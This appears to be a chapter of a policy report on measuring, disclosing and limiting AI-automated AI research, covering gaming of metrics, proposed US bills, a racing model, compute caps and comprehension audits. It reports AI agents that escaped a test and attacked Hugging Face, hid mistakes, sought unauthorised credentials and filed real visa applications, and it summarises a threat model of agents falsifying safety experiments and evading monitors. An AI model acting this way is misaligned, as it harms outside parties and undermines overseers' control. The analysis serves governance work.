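If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads went ten times faster, another 64 per cent went one and a half times faster and the last 10 per cent stayed the same, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster. This is only an illustration, with shares like Anthropic's and invented speeds. The formula needs shares of the time that work would take without AI, while the index counts the work the company does now. The formula also ignores that researchers can do other things while an experiment runs. Still, the example shows how a company could honestly report very extensive automation and less than a doubling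 of speed. METR's later estimate of a roughly twofold speedup fits the same shares with slightly higher speeds.

By the same formula, if AI speeds up 95 per cent of the process a hundredfold, the whole runs about 17 times faster. Automating the last 5 per cent to the same degree raises that to 100 times, so the speed rises almost sixfold while the measured share rises by only five percentage points. Chan and colleagues warn of such a jump and suggest that choosing the research direction is likely to be the last step automated. A company should therefore report which steps still depend on people, because the overall percentage could hide the most important change.

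### How reporting invites gaming

People who know that a figure will be used to judge them find ways to improve it, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. Developers have reasons to push these figures in either direction. OpenAI repeated its ratio of 3.1 in a post about what customers gain by spending more on its products, where a high number helps sales. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will instead understate automation to avoid government intervention. If the ratio fell in the quarter after a law took effect, a regulator would not know whether the research had changed or only the way the developer counted it.

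A company can distort these measures without anyone lying. Suppose an agent works on a six-hour task and a researcher corrects it twice. If the company splits the work into three two-hour tasks, each correction becomes the opening instruction for the next task, and the company records three successes and no interventions. An engineer can retype a few lines and count a file as human work. A cluster manager can label an agent's computing time "evaluation", which may be partly true. If a law required a minimum number of review minutes, staff could leave files open without reading them.

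Attaching a penalty or a ban to a reported figure gives companies more reason to redesign their records to keep it low. Where possible, a regulator should instead use the figures to decide what to investigate, and should require any company that changes a definition to report under both the old and new versions for at least a year.

### A small set for cross-checking

A single measure is easy to game, and collecting all 14 would overwhelm a small agency. It is better to require a few figures from different records, because a company that distorts one would then have to distort others to match.

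| What the company reports | Where the figure comes from | What would reveal a distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power by activity, with agents' own use and the experiments they start shown separately | Chip scheduling logs and bills | Agent-hours that need more computing power than the company reports |
| Agent-hours, hours of human review and actions that agents may take without approval | Agent platform, review tools and access settings | Too few minutes per agent-hour for the review the company claims |
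| Success and intervention rates on a random sample of real tasks, including uncertain ones | Agent transcripts | Different ratings from outsiders, or a sudden fall in average task length |
| Faults found after review, and the share of planted sabotage that monitoring catches | Incident records and controlled tests | Fewer interventions alongside more late faults |
| Best internal model's results on fixed tests, and the computing power used to train it | Test and training records | Rapid progress at a company that reports little automation and no other cause |

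If an agent-hour at some company normally uses 0.2 chip-hours, the 4,960 agent-hours in the earlier example should appear as about 990 chip-hours in the computing report. If the company reports 300, it has either labelled some of the agents' work as something else or found a way to run them with far less computing. Either explanation would be worth knowing, and the chip logs would show which was right.

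The set leaves out lines of code, spending on AI tools and staff estimates of productivity, which companies can still publish. It also leaves out any official figure for the acceleration from AI. An outside assessor with access to all five rows could estimate one, as METR did at Anthropic, but should give a range because a single number would suggest false precision.

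## Designing the duty to disclose

A legislator who has chosen what companies should measure still has to decide who receives the figures, how often, what triggers an extra report and whether a company may refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who disagreed about much of AI policy, made an early proposal in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, an October 2024 article for *Time*. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that year because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems grew more capable, and Ball was sceptical of most AI regulation. They proposed that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model, even if the model is far from release. Developers would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow and their case that a model is safe, and the law would protect employees who raised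 concerns.

The article was short and left most details open. But several proposals from 2026 return to its central idea, a duty that begins when a company discovers something inside its own laboratory.

### What companies would report

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) is a blueprint for federal law. Developers would publish reports on how they evaluate severe risks and "responsibly track progress towards RSI" (recursive self-improvement), with redactions to protect security and trade secrets. They would also share measurements of that progress with CAISI, the federal AI testing body, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. A report on how a company tracks its progress need not include the results, so the measurements might go only to CAISI.

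OpenAI does not specify the measurements but wants CAISI to develop them as an urgent priority. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the blueprint's main requirements depend on things that do not exist yet, including metrics for recursive self-improvement and a body of certified assessors. It thought OpenAI had given single sentences to institutions that would take several years to build. The objection is fair for any official measure of acceleration, but companies could start reporting computing power and rates of human review now, since both come from records they keep or could easily keep.

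ARI bases its plan on records of that kind. Developers would report the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four broad categories, one of which is safety, evaluation and oversight. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work AI has replaced, would only supplement these figures. The statute would set the categories and leave the measurement rules to a regulator. Each filing would also compare the company's practice with ARI's four conditions for meaningful oversight and report the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

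Pairing the description with a number matters. Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 outputs a month and staff examine 500 of them, or 5 per cent. A year later the agents produce 50,000 a month and the same staff still examine 500. The same description of the review process would be true both times, but the figures would show that the examined share had fallen to 1 per cent and the number of unexamined outputs had risen from 9,500 to 49,500.

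The Frontier Act, as introduced in July, would produce much less information about automation. According to IFP, developers would send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They would also report critical safety incidents, noting any connection with internal use, and explain in their public safety frameworks how they review risk assessments before using a model internally. This is close to what California already requires, and it has the same gap for a company that sees no catastrophic risk in its research agents.

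The AI Incident Reporting Act covers particular discoveries. The sponsor's press release, which appears in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, lists models that resist shutdown or try to evade oversight, theft of model weights, and capabilities useful for attacks on critical infrastructure. It also lists evidence that a model can autonomously speed up the development of more powerful AI. Even if this last item were better worded, officials would learn from it what a model can do but not how much the company uses the model.

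Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, CAISI would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, and federal tests of new models would have to measure that ability directly. MeriTalk reports that federal evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures on AI-assisted development, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review and the methods used to produce them. The request for methods is the most useful part, because an official could easily misread the share of work automated without knowing how it was defined.

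The April 2026 paper by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues on internal deployments is more detailed than the bills, down to how long agents work without direction. Its list would be a good starting point for the rules that ARI wants a regulator to write, but a poor fit for the statute itself, because companies change how they run agents every few months.

### Who would read the reports

ARI takes its timetable from securities law. Public companies in the United States file a Form 10-Q with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after each of the first three quarters of the year, and a Form 8-K within four business days of certain important events. Analysts, journalists and rivals search these public filings for errors, and shareholders can sue over false statements.

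The filings ARI proposes would be confidential. The regulator would hold them under security controls, and exemptions from freedom of information law would protect the trade secrets in them. The public would get an annual report that combines the companies' data, and summaries of the safety, evaluation and oversight category, which ARI considers the least commercially sensitive and the most useful to outsiders. The plan therefore follows the reporting schedule of securities law without most of the outside scrutiny, so government examiners would need to do the work that analysts and shareholders do for financial reports.

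Combined figures also protect secrets poorly when few companies file. If the published average for three developers is 40 per cent of computing power used for autonomous work, a developer whose own figure is 20 per cent can work out that the other two average 50 per cent. With only two developers, each could work out the other's exact figure. The regulator could publish ranges, or delay publication until the figures matter less.

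Companies could also disclose research automation in their SEC filings. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose guidance on which AI risks and incidents companies must disclose, and a requirement modelled on the SEC's 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents. The SEC has long experience of handling company reports, and anyone could read the disclosures. But most of these duties apply only to public companies, so a developer could avoid them by staying private. The proposal may soon cover more of the industry, since Anthropic applied for a stock-market listing in October 2026.

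The larger difficulty is that securities law protects investors. The incidents Strauss and colleagues cite include major outages and errors that oblige a company to compensate or help many customers. An agent that ignored its instructions might cost investors nothing, and they might welcome news that AI had doubled the speed of research. A company could reasonably decide that neither event would hurt the share price enough to require a special report.

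If confidential reports went to CAISI, the effectiveness of disclosure would depend heavily on the state of that agency. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the agency has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the agency money and influence. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million, more than eight times the current one.

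A report that only one weak agency can read may never influence a decision. The AI Incident Reporting Act would partly address this by requiring the Department of Commerce to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours in the most serious cases, which include evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously. A disclosure law could extend this to regular filings by requiring that copies go to a few committees. Wider distribution would increase the risk of leaks, but it would also make it harder for an administration to suppress an inconvenient finding.

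### Regular reports and urgent ones

Quarterly reports can still arrive months after a change. Large public companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file a 10-Q. If Congress gave AI developers the same time, the regulator might not learn of a change made on the first day of a quarter for about 130 days. In Ball's "bearish" scenario, where better models arrive every one to two months, a company could develop two to four in that time. ARI would therefore require another filing within four business days after a company discovers a "material shift" in automation. That filing would describe the change and any safeguards it had triggered under the company's safety framework.

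Suppose a developer reviews its weekend logs at 9:00 on a Monday and finds that agents have started planning and launching experiments that researchers used to approve, which has doubled the share of computing power going to autonomous work. It also finds that one agent has escaped from a test and entered another company's server. The first discovery counts as a material change under ARI's plan, and we assume the second meets the Frontier Act's definition of a critical safety incident.

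- **Monday, 9:00:** the company discovers both, and both clocks start.
- **Tuesday:** the first of the four business days, since the day of discovery does not count.
- **Thursday, 9:00:** the 72 hours run out, and the incident report is due.
- **Friday:** the fourth business day, and the material-change filing is due.

If the developer had found both on a Friday at 9:00, the incident report would have been due on Monday at 9:00 and the other filing on Thursday, because the 72-hour deadline includes weekends and the other counts only business days. This difference is sensible because an escaped agent may still be doing damage on a Sunday, whereas a change in how a company does research usually leaves time to calculate the figures properly. The AI Incident Reporting Act allows seven days for every kind of report, which seems slow when an agent is inside somebody else's server. But it lets companies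 file what they know first and add to it later, which any short deadline needs to allow because the cause is often unclear at the start.

These deadlines start when a company notices an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents faces no deadline. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic disclosed the episode in October. It reported the episode to the government itself, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that it hid anything. But if a law measured only the time from discovery, a regulator could not distinguish a developer that checked its logs daily from one that checked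 them twice a year. Each report should give the dates of both the event and its discovery, so that a regulator can see the gap and ask about it.

A disclosure rule also needs to define "discovery" carefully. Under the SEC's cybersecurity rule, a company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains. If engineers find a problem on Monday and a committee judges it material the following Monday, the report is due 11 days after the discovery. The SEC expects companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but they have some discretion over what counts as "unreasonable". ARI's deadline runs from discovery, which is better, though a company could still argue that it had not discovered a material shift until somebody decided the shift was material.

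Many changes will be gradual. If the share of computing power used for autonomous work starts a quarter at 20 per cent and rises by two percentage points a week, it reaches 46 per cent after 13 weeks, though no single week looks important. A fixed trigger solves this problem. For example, the law could require an extra filing whenever the share has risen by 10 points since the last report, in which case the first would fall due in the fifth week. Ten points is arbitrary, and companies might slow the increase at nine to avoid filing, but a slightly wrong trigger does little harm if it only prompts a report.

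OpenAI's blueprint has a different gap. It would require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Six weeks after OpenAI published it, the company's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face. The rule would not have covered that attack unless "deployed" includes use inside the company. ARI's blueprint avoids the problem by defining deployment to include internal use.

### Voluntary reports

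In one week of September 2026, Anthropic published the share of its research that Claude leads, while OpenAI described six incidents in which its models had hidden mistakes, sought unauthorised credentials or otherwise behaved in worrying ways. Both disclosures were useful, but Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* points out that no industry-wide standard exists. Each company therefore chose its own subject and did not have to cover the other's.

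The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would not change this much. Harrigan's office stressed that taking part in federal testing would remain voluntary and that the bill would create no new regulatory mandates, according to MeriTalk. Evaluators could ask for a company's figures on unreviewed work, and the company could decline. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act also relies on voluntary reporting for safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress might agree on a voluntary scheme sooner, and companies may speak more freely under one. But voluntary schemes are worst at the main task, finding the company whose automation has moved furthest beyond its oversight, because that company has the most reason to refuse.

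The White House has used stronger language, but no statute backs it. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he set up on 4 October, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and assigned a senior defence official to design a process. Hoefer also mentions new voluntary federal guidance on preparing for incidents. The head of the task force, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due 120 days after its creation, or about 1 February 2027. However, the task force is concerned with harm from AI agents, and a system for reporting hacks and break-ins could work perfectly without collecting any figures on research automation.

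IFP wants more openness than the other proposals and less compulsion than ARI. It recommends that companies publish a long list of facts about automated research, including:

- how computing power divides between experiments that people design and experiments that AI designs;
- how often people review or intervene in each type of task;
- how far internal models are ahead of public ones;
- how much each source of progress, such as better data or algorithms, contributes.

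IFP would leave all of this to the companies and rely on their employees to press management to publish. It would require disclosure only of information about managing risk: safety frameworks, incidents, and the documents that set out how a model should behave. It would also protect whistleblowers.

This division is hard to defend on IFP's own reasoning. IFP argues that the leading companies in the United States and China probably already know technical facts about the industry, so publishing them would change little, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial concerns. If both claims are right, they support requiring disclosure at least as well as requesting it. A better reason for caution is that nobody yet knows which of these measures are informative, and a statute could require companies to produce the wrong ones for years. Delegating the details to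 a regulator, as ARI proposes, deals with that problem without letting companies opt out.

A compulsory system also has to make it safe for companies to report honestly. Under ARI's plan, companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone, and they could correct honest mistakes. For example, a company would not be fined for reporting that nobody reviewed its agents' changes for a month, but it could still be fined for missing those reviews if its safety framework had promised them weekly. Without this limit on the exemption, a company could avoid the consequences of any violation by disclosing it.

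The Frontier Act may yet move closer to ARI's position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the act's two authors, was rewriting it in November to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December on a combined package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A new version will probably have to start again in the next Congress.

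The table shows the bills as their sponsors first presented them.

| Proposal | What companies report | To whom | How often | Extra report | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | Methods of tracking self-improvement; measurements of it | Methods to the public, measurements to CAISI | No fixed interval | Critical incidents with deployed models | Reports yes; unclear for measurements |
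| ARI blueprint | Computing power used autonomously; human oversight | Regulator, with limited public summaries | Quarterly | Material change, within four business days; safety incidents, promptly | Yes |
| Frontier Act | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Department of Commerce; frameworks to the public | Periodically | Critical incidents, within 72 hours | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities and events, including ability to automate AI research | Department of Commerce; Congress in the gravest cases | No regular report | Within seven days of discovery | Yes |
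| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Internal figures that evaluators request | CAISI | When a company takes part in testing | None | No |
| IFP | Detailed facts on automation; risk management and incidents | Mostly the public | No fixed interval | Incidents | Only for risk management, incidents and model behaviour documents |

### Whether publicity calms a race or speeds it

Publishing these figures would inform voters, and there is some demand for this information. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in November. However, publication would also let rivals see the figures.

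OpenAI argues that without shared measurements, competition could become fiercer and it could be harder to tell when the world needs more safeguards. A company that wrongly believes a competitor is six months ahead might drop a precaution to catch up, and an accurate figure would remove that reason. But if the competitor really is six months ahead, publishing the figure would confirm the company's suspicion and may alarm it.

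Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. At e = 1, a team minds losing as much as a disaster.

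Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. The follower gains from this if s − d is greater than (1 − e) × s, its expected payoff from letting the leader win. That is true whenever s is above d ÷ e. The leader therefore sets its safety at d ÷ e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than e. With complete hostility (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

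Similar reasoning covers teams with less information. A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of c ÷ (1 + e). If neither team knows its own capability, both choose r ÷ (2e), where r is the range of possible capabilities. No safety level can exceed 1. The chances of disaster below are averages over all possible capabilities. A range of 1 means that capability can vary by as much as a team could gain by abandoning safety completely.

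| Range of capability | Hostility (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes the race more dangerous, and in every row the teams that know nothing are the safest. But real companies already know a lot about their own models, so a disclosure law would move them from the fourth column to the fifth. The effect would depend on how much capabilities vary. When capabilities vary little, each team already fears a close race and cuts back on safety, so publicity helps by showing some leaders that they are far enough ahead to be careful. When capabilities vary a lot, strong teams tend to assume they are comfortably ahead, and publicity does harm by revealing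 when the race is close.

The percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a model with one race, one winner, one choice of safety level, and no regulator or voters. Real developers compete repeatedly and can change course after each report. Rivals in the model also learn only about capability, whereas a disclosure law could reveal precautions as well. A company that can see its competitor keeping a burdensome safeguard has less reason to drop its own, although it might also see a chance to get ahead.

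The model is useful for identifying the riskiest kind of fact to publish, which is how close the companies are to one another. Figures on internal AI models' capabilities and the division of computing power would reveal this most directly. If companies sent these figures confidentially to a regulator, rivals would learn little new unless the figures leaked. A company's incidents, review rates and safeguards reveal much less about its position, and they matter most to outsiders who might be harmed. ARI's public summaries roughly follow this distinction.

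The confidential figures could become public after a delay. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, a six-month delay would leave the information about a company's position largely out of date. But the delay would do the most harm during a rapid acceleration, because voters would be reading about models that developers had already replaced several times. The statute should therefore let the regulator publish early, under conditions set in advance, when the figures show that oversight is falling well behind the work.

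## Setting limits on the research itself

A disclosure law can reveal that a company's staff can no longer keep up with the AI agents they supervise, but it gives nobody the power to stop the work, as a limit on the research would. The idea of a red line for self-improvement dates to a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Scientists there, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said that no AI system should improve itself without human approval and assistance.

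The Beijing statement did not specify who would enforce the line or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Later proposals differ widely on both. The strictest would ban the activity until the government permits it, and the mildest would not restrict companies until an emergency.

### Prohibition until safeguards exist

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, according to Stan's report on a summary that Khanna gave CNBC. The agency would write safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and set standards for test environments and kill switches. Independent auditors inside every frontier developer would report directly to the agency, so it would not have to rely on the companies to disclose violations.

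The proposed bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, logging or containment systems, and on anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. Neither offence clearly covers a company that runs a self-improvement loop with every safeguard switched on. A prosecutor would have to argue that using a model to build its successor counts as deploying it. The bill's text may cover this case, but news reports up to early December describe only a plan to introduce the bill.

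The ban is also temporary only if Congress funds the agency and the agency hires experts, writes rules and decides on applications. If Congress later underfunded the agency, the ban would become permanent without a vote to make it so. An expiry date would prevent that, but an administration that disliked the ban could then write no rules and wait for it to expire. A deadline for deciding each application seems better, because a company could ask a court to enforce it.

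The bill would face strong opposition. House Speaker Johnson said in September that he hoped any safeguards would be voluntary, and Trump said the companies would police each other, according to Common Dreams. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January, 11 fewer than they would need to override a veto if every senator voted.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill Sanders and Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligence and restrict systems that could help create it, so it would cover some of the same research.

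### Caps on computing power

A cap would allow automated research but limit how much a company could do. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power used for capabilities research, which is work to make models more capable.

Suppose the law lets a developer with 100,000 chips use 20 per cent of them for autonomous research. If its stock of chips grows 3.3-fold in a year, the allowance rises from 20,000 chips to 66,000, so the amount of research can more than triple while the share stays the same.

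A fixed cap of 20,000 chips would work better, but not for long. If better algorithms tripled each chip's research output every year, 20,000 chips would do nine times as much research after two years. To keep total research steady, the cap would have to fall by two thirds each year. Legislators are unlikely to write that schedule into a statute because nobody knows how large future efficiency gains will be. A regulator would therefore need the authority to lower the cap.

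A cap on the computing power used for automated research is attractive mainly because an inspector can check it against chip logs. The cap has to count the experiments that agents start as well as the computing power the agents themselves use, or a company could comply while agents directed nearly all of its research. Even then, a cap doesn't distinguish careful experiments from reckless ones.

### Waiting periods

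A waiting period limits how quickly each model can contribute to the next. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days in his outline for legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Suppose model A helps build model B, and B helps build model C. With a 90-day wait, each step takes at least 90 days, so the gains can compound at most about four times a year. With a 60-day wait the maximum is about six, and with the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted for itself it is about 26. Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower.

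The company could keep using A during B's waiting period, and might go on producing new models at nearly its old rate. But the limit would become more restrictive as research sped up. A company that built one model a year would go without its newest model's help for about a quarter of the year, while one that built a model every month would always be working with a model about three generations old.

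The rule is useful because it does little at ordinary speeds of progress and doesn't require anyone to predict when an acceleration will start. But it is hard to decide what counts as a new model. If a company retrains the same model every night, the law needs to define how much improvement restarts the clock.

### Conditions on continuing

Other proposals would let companies automate as much as they liked, provided that they met certain conditions. Clymer and colleagues recommended four safeguards in 2025. The first two should be in place by the time agents do most of a company's research and engineering:

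- The company thoroughly understands how it trains and tests its models, and why it believes they are safe.
- It can detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

The other two should be in place by the time agents can rapidly develop catastrophic capabilities:

- The company promptly tells its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research, including in models it has not released.
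- Its security can stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing or copying out its most important software.

Clymer and colleagues worry that an agent with goals of its own could falsify a safety experiment or plant dangerous material in a successor's training data. It could also divert chips from approved experiments and use them to study how to evade its monitors. The first two safeguards therefore have to work even if the agents try to defeat them, unless the company has strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

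These were recommendations for companies. To turn them into a limit on research, a law would have to make further automation conditional on following them. Clymer and colleagues say most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that started when the paper appeared in April 2025 would not be ready until after April 2027. A law that took effect immediately would amount to a ban on further automation for any company that had not started preparing.

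The second safeguard is at least partly feasible now. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Detectors check a model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

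OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what it monitors. A company with a fixed number of chips for its agents would therefore lose about a sixth of the agents' work to monitoring (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2). That is a substantial loss, but far smaller than the loss from a ban. A rule that applied to every developer would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping the monitoring.

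### How a comprehension audit would work

Clymer and colleagues want companies to understand their own research, but they give a regulator no test for it. Bodkin and colleagues proposed one in October 2026. Auditors would examine "contributions", which are meaningful pieces of research such as a new training recipe or the conclusions of an experiment. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result would answer for it, however much of it AI did. The process has six stages:

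1. **Onboarding.** Auditors with expert technical skills spend an extended period inside the company learning its systems and methods, much as a new researcher would.
2. **Monitoring.** They follow code changes, experiments and approvals for large training runs. They also look for signs of declining attention, such as fewer review comments.
3. **Selection.** They choose contributions that look important or poorly understood, and pick some at random so that the results show a trend.
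4. **Examination.** The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find files but not to answer questions.
5. **Response.** The team passes, passes on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fails. After a failure, the company must stop developing the contribution and pause the release of anything that depends on it, including for internal use. Repeated failures can cost a whole unit its right to release models. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force meanwhile.
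6. **Review.** A board looks for trends and inconsistencies across audits, updates the grading standards and publishes what it can.

The team must have understood the work when it approved it, and the short notice is meant to make cramming the night before difficult. For each important question, at least one team member must know the answer.

If a manager approved a training run without reading it and nobody else on the team could explain it, they would fail an audit, but only if the auditors picked that run. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 5 per cent would fail, 17 audits have about a 58 per cent chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99 per cent. Random audits are therefore good at finding a general loss of understanding but poor at finding a single dangerous project.

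Bodkin and colleagues support their proposal with data on code review at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183 per cent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35 per cent, so the figures are roughly consistent with reviewers working as hard as before. But comments are only a rough sign of understanding, and frontier developers may review code differently.

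The audits would also limit speed indirectly. If a team can thoroughly understand 20 major changes a month, it cannot safely approve 200, even if its agents produce that many. The team could combine the 200 into 20 larger changes, so auditors would need to reject any that are too big for anyone to understand well.

Nobody has tried the audits at a frontier developer, and the first pilot would have no binding consequences. There are few qualified auditors, and those who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it. The audits also test understanding rather than safety, so a team could pass by explaining how it had built something dangerous.

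### Thresholds that move resources

IFP wants to start with a careful analysis of which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would then face incentives to move chips and staff out of those activities. These resources could go into serving customers and building applications, or into research that makes models safer and society better able to withstand attacks.

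IFP believes that research paced in this way might still improve models much faster than it does today. IFP would accept a near-term measure only if it focuses on serious and irreversible harm, does little to slow the spread of existing AI, and has benefits even if the risks prove small. Any regulatory body the measure creates should be hard to misuse.

This plan could win support from people who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because those who don't expect one can agree to a threshold they think no company will ever reach. But IFP doesn't specify the thresholds or the incentives. The incentives would have to be large, because a company that believed it was months from an automated researcher would not give that up for a modest tax credit.

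Moving chips to customers may also just postpone the research, because the company can spend the revenue on more chips. If it then resumed the restricted research with a larger cluster, the delay would have allowed more time for safety work but made the later race faster.

### Halts by order

An emergency power restricts research only after an official finds a specific danger. ARI would let senior officials in named offices halt development, internal deployment or release. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

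Once the government had applied, the order would stay in force while the court heard the case on a fast schedule, but it would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI does not say how long the period should be, though its length matters more than the 72 hours. A long period could stop a company for months on an unproven claim, while a short one could end a justified halt because a judge was slow.

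The Frontier Act, as introduced, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November but had not released bill text a week later. According to the same article, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. That bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Either limit could exclude an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which an unreleased model carried out during a test.

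Officials can only halt activity they know about. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so a halt order issued at that point could have prevented another attack but not the first. ARI would reduce this problem by requiring government examiners to report imminent dangers immediately.

Emergency powers are also badly suited to a gradual acceleration, because the harm may never be imminent. ARI has a separate provision that fits this case better. It would require every company's safety framework to cover automated research and state when the company must stop. Further development or deployment would halt while the adequacy of a safeguard was in dispute.

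The table applies the limits to three situations. In the first, agents double the pace of research, and the staff can explain all of the work. In the second, research goes at its usual pace, but managers approve training runs without reviewing them. In the third, an agent breaks out of a hacking test.

| Limit | Fast research that staff understand | Ordinary pace, plans unread | Agent escapes from a test |
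|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's ban, as reported | Allowed if human direction takes it outside the ban | Allowed if a signature does | Outside the ban, though the bill's containment standards would apply |
| Cap on computing power | Slowed once it reaches the cap | Slowed once it reaches the cap | No direct effect |
| 90-day wait | Slowed | Slowed | No direct effect |
| Comprehension audits | Allowed | Stopped, if auditors choose the run | No direct effect |
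| IFP's thresholds | Redirected if a threshold measures speed | Redirected if a threshold measures oversight | Depends on the threshold |
| ARI's emergency order | Allowed without evidence of imminent harm | Allowed without evidence of imminent harm | Stopped once officials know |

A legislator who fears speed should look to caps and waits, and one who fears the loss of human understanding should look to audits.

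### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI has published rare evidence on how a company responds to a limit. After discovering on 20 July that its agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down the service in which models run code during training, then restored it with restrictions. Computing power fell sharply for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

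On 7 August OpenAI added a narrower restriction. It allowed Astra, the model it released in September, to run only in more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall, according to OpenAI.

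OpenAI gave percentages, not totals, but together they fix the proportions. If A is Astra's original allocation and O is everyone else's, then 0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, which makes O about 2.9 times A. For every 1,000 chips in use before the restriction, the change looks like this:

| Models | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 255 | 104 |
| All others | 745 | 873 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 |

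A restriction that removed more than half of Astra's computing power reduced the total by only about 2 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that this happened at a company that wanted the restriction to work. A company that resented a legal limit would probably look harder for substitutes.

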